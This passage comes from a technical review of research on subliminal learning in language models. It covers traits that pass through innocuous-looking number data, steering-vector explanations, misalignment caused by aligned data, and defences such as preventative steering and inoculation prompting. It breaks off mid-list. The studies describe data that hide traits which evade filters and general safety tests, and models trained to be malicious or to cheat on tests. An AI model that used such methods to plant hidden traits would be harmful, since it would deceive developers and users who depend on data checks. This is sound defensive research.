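Blank and colleagues studied language models, where the teacher has a prompt instead of changed weights. They propose that the prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the student learns this vector. They define two differences of means, both on number prompts:

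- **The teacher vector** is the original model's average activation with the cat prompt minus its average activation with a neutral prompt.
- **The student vector** is the finetuned student's average activation minus the original model's, both with the neutral prompt. This is a finetuning shift.

The cosine between the student's shift and the teacher vector rose steadily during training, for every trait they tried. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, it stayed at about 0.1. They then intervened on both vectors:

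| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector from the prompted teacher while it writes the data | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Add the teacher vector to a model with no cat prompt while it writes the data | Students acquire the trait |
| Add the student vector to the original model | The original model shows the trait |
| Replace the student's component along the student vector with the original model's | More than half of the trait disappears |

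Blank and colleagues chose the layer and strength separately for each test, so their results show that one vector can carry much of the trait but don't provide a standard method for finding it. They acknowledge that the vector doesn't explain the whole effect in Qwen.

The theorem's algebra suggests why a student would learn such a vector. Suppose the teacher is the original model with a small vector v added to its residual stream. Put v in place of Δ_T, and let K be the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations. The same steps give

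−g·v ≈ (Kv)ᵀF(Kv) ≥ 0

where g is the average activation gradient on the teacher's outputs, summed over the positions where v was added. To first order, then, the gradient component along v is never attenuating, whatever v stands for. It could even be a random vector. As always, the weights may not follow the activation gradient, and filtering the data changes the average.

Blank and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Their students learned the steering vector from steered teachers even when the vector was random. Within 1,000 steps, the cosine between the student's shift and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.5 in every case. The student's behaviour changed noticeably only when the vector could also change the original model's behaviour.

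They also averaged the activation gradient over 1,024 samples of numbers from a prompted cat teacher, did the same for numbers from the neutral model, and compared the difference with the teacher vector. The cat numbers pushed slightly more toward the vector than the neutral ones did. Adding half the teacher vector at the position where the assistant's answer begins lowered the loss on the cat teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the improvement from restoring the cat prompt.

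This account also helps predict which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often steering the original Qwen model with the teacher's vector for an animal made it name that animal. This steering rate had a correlation of 0.752 with the student's preference for the animal after training. The rate was zero for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. The model was easy to steer toward peacocks, but the preference for them transferred only after ten epochs of training, not after two.

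A developer could compute the steering rate before any finetuning, but would need the teacher's prompt. The rate shows whether a known preference is likely to transfer, but doesn't help find an unknown preference in a file of numbers.

### The optimiser and the rank of the update

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient descent failed to transmit the preference even with the learning rate adjusted to reach about the same training loss as Adam. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA's weights, whose very large gradients outweigh the weak push along the teacher vector in the plain update. Adam shrinks the steps of these weights. When they froze the tenth of the weights to which Adam gives the smallest steps and trained the rest at one common learning rate, the preference appeared again. Adam may therefore matter here only because it limits the steps of a few weights.

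Transmission fails under plain gradient descent, which is odd because that is the only optimiser the theorem covers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only rules out a first step away from the teacher. A step can meet that condition while going almost entirely in other directions. But the theorem can't fully explain subliminal learning in language models.

A concurrent study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), instead found similar transmission with plain stochastic gradient descent, AdamW and the recent optimiser Muon. Blank and colleagues attribute that study's result with plain gradient descent to tuning, but they couldn't reproduce it with the same settings. Until someone explains the difference, it isn't safe to assume that avoiding Adam prevents subliminal learning.

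The two groups agree that full finetuning doesn't transmit the preference. Nief and colleagues also varied the rank of the LoRA matrices in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the teacher's animal:

| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 16.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
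| 32 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 13.5 | 37.1 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 |

For each animal, the effect is strongest at one rank and weakens or vanishes at higher and lower ranks. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, but the size of the training steps may explain part of the pattern. They report a single learning rate and set α equal to the rank. Adam's first step changes every entry of the matrix B by about the same amount, so the resulting change in a layer's output grows roughly in proportion to the rank and should be about 64 times as large at rank 512 as at rank 8. Blank and colleagues used half the learning rate and a smaller α, and they transmitted the cat preference at rank 64, where Nief and colleagues found almost no effect. Tuning the learning rate separately for each rank would show how much rank itself matters.

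Full finetuning may also weaken the effect without eliminating it. When Blank and colleagues fully finetuned students on data from steered teachers, the students' shifts still had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the teacher's vector, and their behaviour moved toward the trait, though less than with LoRA.

Subliminal learning also depends on the text around the question. With rank-64 LoRA, Nief and colleagues' students of an owl-loving teacher named owls in 21.4% of answers under Qwen's default system prompt, also used in training, and in 1.0% under an empty one. For cats and eagles, applying the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt preserved most of the effect, while applying them everywhere except that word removed it.

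This fits how a weight update carries over to new prompts. The default system prompt comes before the user's message, and each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. The activations at "Qwen" and their Jacobians with respect to the weights are therefore the same in training and testing, so a weight update changes these activations by the same amount in both. The changed activations can then affect later tokens through attention.

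### Other explanations of the hidden signal

In 2025, Amir Zur and colleagues proposed an early explanation called token entanglement. The output vectors of unrelated tokens overlap, much as features do in superposition, so raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of "087", and training on "087" may then raise that of "owl". But Simon Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer when they restricted training to tokens that weren't entangled. Blank and colleagues add that a student model that has acquired a preference for cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word "cat" more likely, the word should appear in those answers too.

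Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. When they left these positions out of the loss, the effect disappeared. This fits the gradient calculation, since p − p_T is zero where teacher and student assign the same probabilities, and the average gradient vanishes there. The finding locates the signal but doesn't explain why training on a few unexpected digits should strengthen a preference for cats.

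Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) showed that data can give a student model a bias without coming from a biased teacher. According to Blank and colleagues, the method selects part of an existing dataset so that training on it gives the student a bias that the full data didn't have. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute such effects to log-linearity, an approximately linear structure in the model's log-probabilities. A developer who checks only where each example came from could therefore miss a hidden signal.

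#### Meaning or noise

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that the signal depends mostly on accidental connections in the weights rather than on meaningful associations. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives, and a careful reader could in principle find an association like that. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful associations. Instead, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large with the noise in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

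This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry the signal, and the theorem applies equally to them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models. Noise may also make a model's preferences easier to shift, and Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they tried only one version of the test.

They also compared prompted teachers with steered ones, and some of their results conflict with Blank and colleagues':

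- On data from steered teachers, Gemma's average activation gradients aligned with each teacher's own steering vector. The pattern was weaker in Llama. On data from prompted teachers, the gradients had no recognisable connection with the animal.
- Students of steered teachers shifted along the teacher's vector, most clearly at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers didn't, even though they had learned the preference.
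- A single steering vector trained directly on steered data changed preferences more than LoRA did. One trained on prompted data didn't reliably transmit the preference.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from the request "Tell me about" followed by the animal's name, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the cat prompt when the model was about to write numbers. A prompted student could move along the second vector but not the first. This doesn't explain why the directly trained vector failed, since training could have given it any direction at one layer. The two studies also used different models, so a natural next step would be to measure Blank and colleagues' teacher vector in Hadley and Gultepe's models.

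Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the original model's activations on the data, even when steered teachers generated it. For such data, gradients contain information that activations don't. But Hadley and Gultepe used a list of animals, with a vector for each, to recognise the signal in the gradients, and they doubt they would have identified it without the list.

#### Transfer to related traits

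The student may also acquire a trait different from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) trained students on data from teachers that loved one of 30 colours, animals or cities, and measured how much the log-probability of each of the 30 answers rose. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, data from an emerald-loving teacher could raise "green" more than "emerald". Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss much of what the student learned.

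The gains were concentrated among similar traits across five models, whether the data were numbers, code, maths solutions or random tokens. Accidental connections could produce this pattern, although Hadley and Gultepe expect them to scramble the similarity between, say, lions and tigers. An arbitrary mapping can preserve similarity. If "lion" and "tiger" prompts shift the activations in similar directions, any roughly linear mapping to number probabilities will turn them into similar datasets, even if the numbers themselves mean nothing.

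Zhao and Zhong also tested which measurements predict the pattern of transfer. In twelve settings with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they added each teacher prompt's activation shift to the original model and recorded how every answer's log-probability changed. These changes correlated with actual transfer at 0.35 to 0.81. Three measures based on token entanglement did worse in every setting, with correlations no higher than 0.44. This supports the steering-vector account, including for prompted teachers, although a correlation doesn't prove that the vector causes the transfer.

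Early in training, at step 43, the students had changed in much the same way whatever the teacher's favourite colour. Most had become less likely to answer "blue", the original model's usual choice, and more likely to name almost any other colour. The correlation between the steering measurements and the transfer between different colours rose from 0.15 at that step to 0.74 by step 471. When the teacher's favourite was vermilion, several reds became more likely together over the first 50 steps, but by the end "red" had gained 10.89 nats and "vermilion" 0.16. A short trial run might therefore detect a shift without identifying the final trait.

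### Misalignment from aligned data

In subliminal learning, a teacher's trait is hidden in the data. Data can also cause misbehaviour when there is no biased teacher and every example is appropriate. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, finetuned four Llama and Qwen models on answers that are good advice in one setting and bad advice in another. For instance, researchers should keep their data so that others can check the results, but an app shouldn't keep users' sensitive data for no reason. Each training set had about 1,000 examples, and a judge model had removed the few that looked misaligned.

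| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. The damage stayed mostly within the matching subject, unlike in emergent misalignment. On Betley's eight questions, at most 2.0% of any finetuned model's answers were misaligned, so a general safety test would probably miss the problem. In the privacy experiment, adding good answers to questions from the affected subject reliably helped, but adding general safety examples didn't, even at four times the amount of the original data.

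Bakman and colleagues attribute the effect to how finetuning shifts the model's activations. They averaged the change that finetuning made to the activations on the training questions. Shifting the activations on other questions in this direction triggered the misaligned behaviour. Before finetuning, the model represented the test questions much like the training questions, so finetuning shifted both in similar ways. The model learned to recommend keeping data and also did so on questions about app users.

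The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so the transfer is larger than it would be for an arbitrary pair of subjects. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the misalignment but didn't remove it, so shared wording explains only part of the effect. Bakman and colleagues also report the effect in Dolly, a dataset that wasn't designed to produce it.

Measuring gradients against an "evil" vector would be a poor safeguard here, since the training answers aren't malicious. The gradients might have a component that amplifies a "keep the data" direction, but the developer wants the model to favour keeping data when it answers research questions. To make a useful forecast, someone would first have to think of asking about app users, then estimate how the weight update changes the model's answers about them.

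## Adding the trait during training to keep it from being learned

Filtering removes only the harmful examples that a developer can find, and some harmful datasets pass every filter. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting instead keep all the data, but give the model the unwanted trait during finetuning and remove it afterwards.

### Two ways to supply the trait

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in 2025, in the paper that introduced persona vectors. While the model trains, they add a fixed multiple of the trait's persona vector to the residual stream at every token:

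h̃ₜ = hₜ + εv

Here ε sets the strength of the added vector v, which stays fixed during finetuning and is removed afterwards. Although adding an "evil" vector to an ordinary model makes it malicious, a model finetuned this way ends up much less malicious than one finetuned on the same data without the vector.

Inoculation prompting adds the trait through a prompt during training, and two teams published it under that name in 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on GSM8K maths solutions that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these solutions without such a prompt learns both habits. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish.", the model answered unrelated questions in English once the prompt was removed, though it still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about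 capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to the training data made models far less misaligned after finetuning on insecure code, on reward hacking (answers that satisfy the grader without doing the task), and on odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. But the prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour fairly accurately. When a model was trained to write insecure code only if a trigger string appeared in the request, the plain "evil" prompt gave much less protection than one describing an assistant that turns evil when it sees an unusual token.

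In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the model cheated less and solved more problems after training than when they didn't. With two of the four prompts, it solved more problems than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Prompts unrelated to cheating were much less effective.

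### Why supplying a trait can prevent it

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that preventative steering works because the steering vector already supplies the trait, so the model can fit the data without shifting its weights in that direction.

A model with a single number shows how this works. Let a be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, and suppose the data fit best when the total amount is 1:

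L = ½(a + ε − 1)²

The push on a is 1 − a − ε. Suppose that a starts at 0.

- With ε = 0, training raises a to 1, and the model learns the trait.
- With ε = 1, the total is right from the start, so a stays at 0.
- With ε = 2, the vector supplies too much, and training lowers a to −1. Once the vector is gone, the model has less of the trait than it began with.

Training always ends at a = 1 − ε, wherever a starts, so strong steering should also remove a trait the model already has.

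With an inoculation prompt, the amount of the trait added depends on how the model responds to the prompt. A request for malice should shift the activations roughly as far as malicious answers require, which corresponds to an ε a little below 1. This would leave little of the trait to learn but wouldn't push the weights away from it, so inoculation prompts should work better for preventing a new trait than for removing an existing one.

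A real trait isn't a single number, and the weights can fit malicious text in ways unrelated to v. Grant and colleagues measured how closely the two methods follow this pattern.

### Comparing the methods at equal cost

They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes over the 4,681 malicious answers. For steering, they added the "evil" vector at layer 20. For inoculation, they put a prompt before the user's first message in each example, drawn at random from a small bank of "evil" prompts. GPT-4.1-mini then rated 200 answers from each finetuned model for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

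Either method can look better at a higher strength, so Grant and colleagues matched the strengths by how much each method interfered with learning a harmless habit. They converted every malicious response to capital letters and trained on the result. Without a defence, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers to new questions were capitals. They chose the smallest prompt bank that kept at least half of that percentage, which had three prompts and gave 54.8%. The closest steering strength was ε = 2, with 50.8%.

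On the ordinary malicious data, these settings and some stronger and weaker ones gave the following scores:

| Defence during training | "Evil" score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7 |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 63.3 |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 33.3 |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 2.8 |
| Inoculation, one fixed prompt | 1.7 |
| Inoculation, three prompts | 31.6 |
| Inoculation, ten prompts | 75.7 |

The two methods are about equally effective at the matched settings. The strongest settings prevent nearly all of the malice, but they also prevent most of the capital letters. With a single "evil" prompt, only 2.4% of letters are capitals.

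This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' finding that a Spanish prompt left capitalisation largely intact. Grant and colleagues traced much of the difference to the training recipe. When the Spanish answers were translations, Grant and colleagues' recipe preserved 35% of the capitalisation under the Spanish prompt. Computing the loss only on response tokens raised this to 92%, and using Tan and colleagues' full recipe raised it to 98%. When the model had written the Spanish answers itself, even the full recipe preserved only 58%. The selectivity of inoculation therefore depends on the data and the recipe as well as the prompt.

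The methods differed most on a model that was already malicious. Grant and colleagues took a model that scored 91.7 and trained it further on the same data. Steering at ε = 2 lowered its final score by 61 points compared with no defence, while the three inoculation prompts lowered it by less than one point. At each strength they tried, steering brought the malicious model and the original model to nearly the same final score, as the one-number model predicts.

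Training with a fixed prompt slightly reduced a trait the model already had. A milder model began with a trait score of 34.3, and training it with single prompts lowered the score to 25.5 on average, compared with 30.3 with no defence and 2.1 with steering.

### The push along the "evil" vector

Before training, Grant and colleagues computed the activation gradients on 200 malicious sequences with each defence in place. The table shows the average cosine between −gₜ and the "evil" vector at layer 20.

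| Added to the forward pass | Average cosine | Push on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | amplifying |
| "Evil" vector, ε = 2 | −0.0214 | attenuating |
| "Evil" prompts | 0.0023 | close to zero |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | amplifying |

Steering overshoots and reverses the push, while the "evil" prompts nearly cancel it, as the one-number model would suggest.

Adding almost any vector during training creates a push against that vector, so a reversed sign isn't enough to show that the vector protects against anything. A random vector of the same length as the "evil" vector created an even stronger push against itself. But the data had not been pushing toward the random direction, and the push toward "evil" remained. Training with the random vector left 98% of the malice.

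The push also changes during training. In the steered run, the cosine with the vector present moved toward zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, measured on the first 100 sequences. When Grant and colleagues measured the same weights without the vector, the cosine rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. The one-number model shows the same pattern at ε = 2, where the push goes from −1 to 0 with the vector and from 1 to 2 without it. The weights have learned to offset the vector, so they would need a larger change to fit the malicious data without it.

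In the run with inoculation prompts, the cosine moved from 0.0016 to −0.0047. The model's malice rose gradually, whereas under steering it jumped early and then levelled off.

#### Changes in the activations

Grant and colleagues also repeated their one-step check of the real change in activations, taking the step both with and without a defence. They then removed the defence and compared how far each update had moved the activations toward the "evil" vector. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which the defended update moved the activations less toward "evil", or further away from it, than the undefended update did.

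| Layer | Steering | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 88% | 67% |
| 20 | 100% | 93% |
| 24 | 100% | 93% |

This is better evidence than the cosines alone because it includes the effect of the shared weights, but it has the same limits as the original check.

The finetuning shifts at the end of training follow the same order. Along the "evil" vector, the undefended model moved by +5.7, the inoculated one by +2.2 and the steered one by −7.0.

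These shifts don't match the models' behaviour. The steered model projects less onto the "evil" vector than the original model does, but it scores 33.3 for evil and the original scores 0. The inoculated model is about as malicious as the steered one, although their shifts have opposite signs. Some of this mismatch may arise because Grant and colleagues measured the projections on the training texts and the malice on new questions. The model probably also learns part of its malice through directions other than v.

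The gradients suggest this too, since most of the change that steering makes to them lies outside v. One direction accounts for 65.2% of the squared size of that change, but its cosine with the "evil" vector is only 0.254, and at most about 8% of the whole change lies along the vector. Inoculation changes the gradient more diffusely, and the main direction of that change has a cosine of 0.154 with the vector.

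### How the push is related to the loss

Inoculation prompts lower the loss on malicious answers from 3.703 to 3.358 nats per token, while neutral prompts raise it slightly. Steering at ε = 2 raises the loss to 3.968, about as much as a random vector does, and still protects the model. The steering result doesn't fit the common explanation of both methods, that the prompt or vector "explains away" the trait in the data, because explaining it away should lower the loss.

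The chain-rule formula from earlier shows how this is possible. As ε grows, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = Σₜ gₜ·v

where gₜ is the activation gradient with the vector already in place. As long as the push is amplifying, the sum is negative, and adding more of the vector lowers the loss. Once the push becomes attenuating, adding more raises it. The loss is therefore lowest exactly where the summed push changes sign.

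For moderate strengths, one can approximate the loss by a parabola:

L(ε) ≈ L(0) − pε + ½cε²

Here p is the push toward the feature before steering, and c is the curvature. The push at strength ε is p − cε, which changes sign at ε = p/c. But the loss doesn't return to its original value until ε = 2p/c. Between these two strengths, steering pushes the weights away from the trait even though the loss is still lower than without steering. Above 2p/c, the loss is higher than without steering, and training can lower it by making the model less malicious.

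On the "evil" data, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The two points need not coincide, because the average weights tokens differently from the sum. At ε = 2, the loss was higher than without steering. But in Qwen3-4B, ε = 2 was in the middle range. The push was attenuating, the loss was 0.112 nats lower than without steering, and the "evil" score after training fell from 90.4 to 42.2. Steering can therefore protect a model whether it raises or lowers the loss.

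Grant and colleagues checked the relation on 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt. The summed push changed sign at the minimum of the loss every time. This follows from calculus, so the check mainly confirms that they computed the gradients correctly. More informatively, the "evil" prompts moved the minimum from ε = 0.75 to 0.25. The loss was then lowest with less of the vector added, which suggests that a prompt and a vector have partly the same effect.

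The prompts reduced the loss by only about 9%. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from ordinary uncertainty about wording, which no prompt about malice could remove. Grant and colleagues haven't measured the loss separately on the tokens that express the trait, where an explanation based on surprise predicts the largest drop.

At ε = 1, which is past the minimum of the loss, the finished model still scored 63.3 for evil, although the one-number model predicts that steering at the minimum would be enough to keep the trait out. An attenuating push at one layer at the start of training is evidently not enough.

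By the same reasoning, steering *away* from a trait during training should make the model learn more of it, because the weights have to make up for what the vector removes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. Subtracting the persona direction during finetuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same size lowered it. These results come from only one run per condition.

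### Forecasts made before training

If the gradient shows what a vector will do, researchers can test a vector on a dataset without finetuning. Grant and colleagues used this approach to test whether the vectors for evil and sycophancy would each protect against the other trait. At a strength of 5, the "evil" vector made the push strongly attenuating along both persona vectors, with cosines of −0.037 or lower at some layer. The "sycophantic" vector did the same along its own direction, but the push along "evil" remained amplifying at layer 20, with a cosine of 0.007. They therefore expected the "evil" vector to protect against sycophancy, but did not expect the "sycophantic" vector to protect against evil.

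| Training data | Vector | Strength | Trait score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | None | – | 91.7 |
| Evil | "Evil" | 1.5 | 44.5 |
| Evil | "Sycophantic" | 5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | None | – | 94.1 |
| Sycophantic | "Sycophantic" | 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Sycophantic | "Evil" | 5 | 59.2 |

Both forecasts were right. The two vectors have similar lengths, so the difference in their effects doesn't come from one being larger. It also couldn't have been predicted from the angle between them, which is the same in both directions. But this is only one pair of traits, and the effects differ only in degree. The "evil" vector needed more than three times the strength to match the "sycophantic" one on sycophantic data, and at a strength of 3 it lowered the score only to 77.4.

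Two further forecasts on Qwen3-4B were also correct. The data in pirate speech pushed the model toward the "pirate" vector, and steering reversed the push. Training with the vector at strength 3 lowered the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5. The data with invented facts pushed the model slightly away from the "hallucinating" vector even without steering, so there was nothing to reverse. As forecast, steering failed there, and the score was 98.5, compared with 99.2 with no defence.

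#### Where the forecasts fail

The sign and size of the gradient shift predict the trait score less reliably in other settings. For each method, the table shows the change in gradient cosine before training and the trait score after training. Grant and colleagues chose the strengths separately for each row, again by matching how much of a harmless habit the model could still learn.

| Model and trait | Score, no defence | Steering: shift | Steering: score | Inoculation: shift | Inoculation: score |
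|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | 91.6 | −0.0336 | 32.8 | −0.0099 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 94.2 | −0.0220 | 37.1 | −0.0057 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 99.3 | −0.0526 | 86.0 | −0.0033 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 90.4 | −0.0420 | 42.2 | −0.0117 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 92.6 | −0.0360 | 62.5 | −0.0090 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 90.9 | −0.0680 | 55.8 | −0.0098 | 0.9 |

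Hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest case where the gradient made steering look more effective than it was. The data's gradient pushed the model toward hallucination, and steering reversed that push by a wide margin, but the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Inoculation protected the model better, even though it shifted the gradient only about a sixteenth as much.

The size of the gradient shift does not predict which method will work better. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering shifted the gradient seven times as far as inoculation did, but the steered model's "evil" score was 55.8 and the inoculated model's was 0.9. Imperfect matching could explain part of this difference, because the inoculated model also learned somewhat less of the harmless habit, with 83% capitals compared with 97%. Yet raising the steering strength from 6 to 9 lowered the steered model's "evil" score only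 to 23.1.

A defence can also succeed when the gradient does not predict it. Steering completely prevented Qwen2.5-7B from learning to answer in Spanish, although the push at that strength was slightly amplifying. The Spanish vector disrupts the model so much that the loss rises by several nats, and the push changes sign more than once as ε grows. The relation between the loss minimum and the push still holds there, but the push measured at a single strength is almost arbitrary. In Qwen2.5-7B, the push on sycophancy was slightly attenuating from the start, like the push on hallucination in Qwen3-4B, but steering protected against sycophancy.

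The gradient at the first step also can't be used to predict how much protection is lost when the prompt varies from example to example. Training with a single sycophancy prompt lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 5.6 on average, but varying the prompt among a bank of five lowered it only to 79.5, even though the average gradients were similar. This may be because the effects of a single prompt build up when it is repeated at every step, while those of changing prompts don't.

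The measurement is most useful to developers for rejecting steering vectors that, when added at moderate strengths, still leave the gradients pushing the model toward the trait. It takes at most a few minutes to compute, but a vector that passes still needs a trial run.

### Why inoculation prompts work

#### Less left to learn

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the optimisation pressure to change the model's general behaviour. In the earlier mixture of possible authors, a long and clearly malicious answer raises the probability of a malicious author to nearly 1, and the push toward that author equals the rise. The push is about 0.99 if the probability was 0.01 before the answer, but only about 0.1 if the prompt had already raised it to 0.9.

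Their best evidence is an experiment that keeps the prompt's wording fixed and changes only what it means to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in capitals under the prompt "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. Their control prompts for insecure code gave a similar result. A prompt mentioning that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention an error did not.

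Tan and colleagues explain Betley's educational control in the same way. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Leon Bergen and colleagues, 2026) offers the same kind of explanation, and Grant and colleagues cite it alongside Chen's paper for the idea of explaining away. This kind of explanation is supported by the drop in loss under inoculation prompts. But loss rises under strong steering, so the explanation can't account for preventative steering in the same way.

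#### Prompts that bring out the trait

If the prompt works by supplying the trait, prompts that elicit the trait more strongly should better protect the model from learning it. Wichers and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before finetuning. The correlation with protection after finetuning was 0.90 for a false pattern in restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 each for sycophancy and for cheating in Mixtral, another open model.

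This rule is useful for choosing prompts and fits the calculation above, but it has exceptions. Three instructions elicited a lot of sycophancy but did a poor job of keeping the model from learning it. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". None of the prompts made the base Qwen2 model cheat before training, yet they all helped. That model hadn't learned to follow instructions, but it may have learned to during the finetuning, in which case the prompts would have begun to elicit cheating partway through.

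Gradients weren't much better for ranking the prompts. Across nine sycophancy prompts, Grant and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the gradient cosine and the final score, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

If inoculation prompts work only by eliciting the trait, they might be equivalent to steering vectors. To test this, Grant and colleagues averaged the change that the "evil" prompts made to the activations at each layer, then added these averages at all 28 layers during training instead of using the prompts. The trained model scored 13.0 for evil, so the vectors protected at least as well as the prompts. But the gradients produced with the vectors had an average cosine of only 0.43 with those produced under the prompts, compared with 0.67 for the gradients with no defence. A prompt affects each token differently, which a constant vector can't reproduce.

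#### Behaviour tied to the training context

Maxime Riché and nielsrolf (2026) offer a less reassuring explanation, based on their finding that a prompt can have a conditioning effect, in which the model links what it learns to the training context. Removing the prompt then hides the learned behaviour by removing its cue.

In Grant and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant prompts protected less well than relevant ones, so not just any cue is enough. Training with random facts in the prompt preserved 97% of the malice, and neutral instructions preserved 95%. Results for prompts about sycophancy varied widely, with "evil" scores from 12.1 to 84.0.

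Other results do support an explanation based on context. Grant and colleagues trained all their models under one system prompt. When they tested the models under Qwen's default system prompt instead, the inoculated model's score fell from 31.6 to 1.2 and the steered model's from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. The malice that remained after either defence therefore appeared mostly in the training context. And when the malicious data were in capital letters, a single prompt asking only for capitals prevented about 80% of the malice. The model seems to associate the rest of the behaviour with a cue only if the cue predicts something conspicuous about the answers.

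Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt like "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models, even though the prompt hadn't appeared in training and didn't ask for malice. They describe this as unexplained. An inoculated model needs testing under several system prompts, including ones that resemble the training data, because a low score without a system prompt may mean only that the trait is harder to elicit.

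Both explanations can be true. A relevant prompt leaves less for the weights to learn, and what they do learn may depend on the prompt being present. Testing checkpoints from throughout an inoculated run, with and without the prompt, could separate the two effects. If there is less to learn, malice measured with the prompt should rise little from its starting level. If the model learns to show the behaviour only with the prompt, malice should keep rising when the prompt is present and stay low when it is absent.

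Nadaf measured how an inoculating prompt affects the first Adam step alone. He put text before the training examples that made the bad behaviour unsurprising, so that it revealed little about the speaker, and compared this with a scrambled version of the same length. The inoculating text made the first step push less toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions. For a step that changes every weight by one millionth, the difference was 1.48 nats, slightly more than the 1.3-nat difference between insecure code and its educational version. The scrambled text had about a tenth of the effect. The cosine also fell, so the step changed direction rather than just getting smaller.

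Nadaf didn't run a full finetune with this prompt. His runs on insecure and educational code are a reason for caution, because the educational version looked better at the first step but not in the judged answers.

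## Editing gradients and activations to test cause and effect

Data that teach a trait usually push the activations along its feature direction before training begins, but this doesn't show that the push causes the learning. Malicious text differs from ordinary text in many ways, and the gradient component along v may only be correlated with whatever makes the model malicious. To test whether it is the cause, researchers have to change that component while keeping the rest of training the same.

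A test of necessity removes a component of the gradients or activations while the model trains on data that normally teach the trait. If the model learns the trait anyway, the component wasn't necessary. A test of sufficiency adds the component while the model trains on data that don't teach the trait, and checks whether the trait appears. Both tests need a control that makes the same edit along an unrelated direction, and a check that the model still writes sensible answers, because a broken model's trait score means little. A component can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has several ways of learning the trait.

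### Three edits to the gradient

Grant and colleagues ran both tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. During the backward pass, they computed the component c = −gₜ·v for every token at the output of all 28 layers, with the "evil" vector v scaled to length 1. They then changed c in one of three ways before the gradient reached the weights:

- **Attenuate:** replace c with −|c|, so that every token pushes away from the feature.
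- **Amplify:** replace c with |c|, so that every token pushes toward it.
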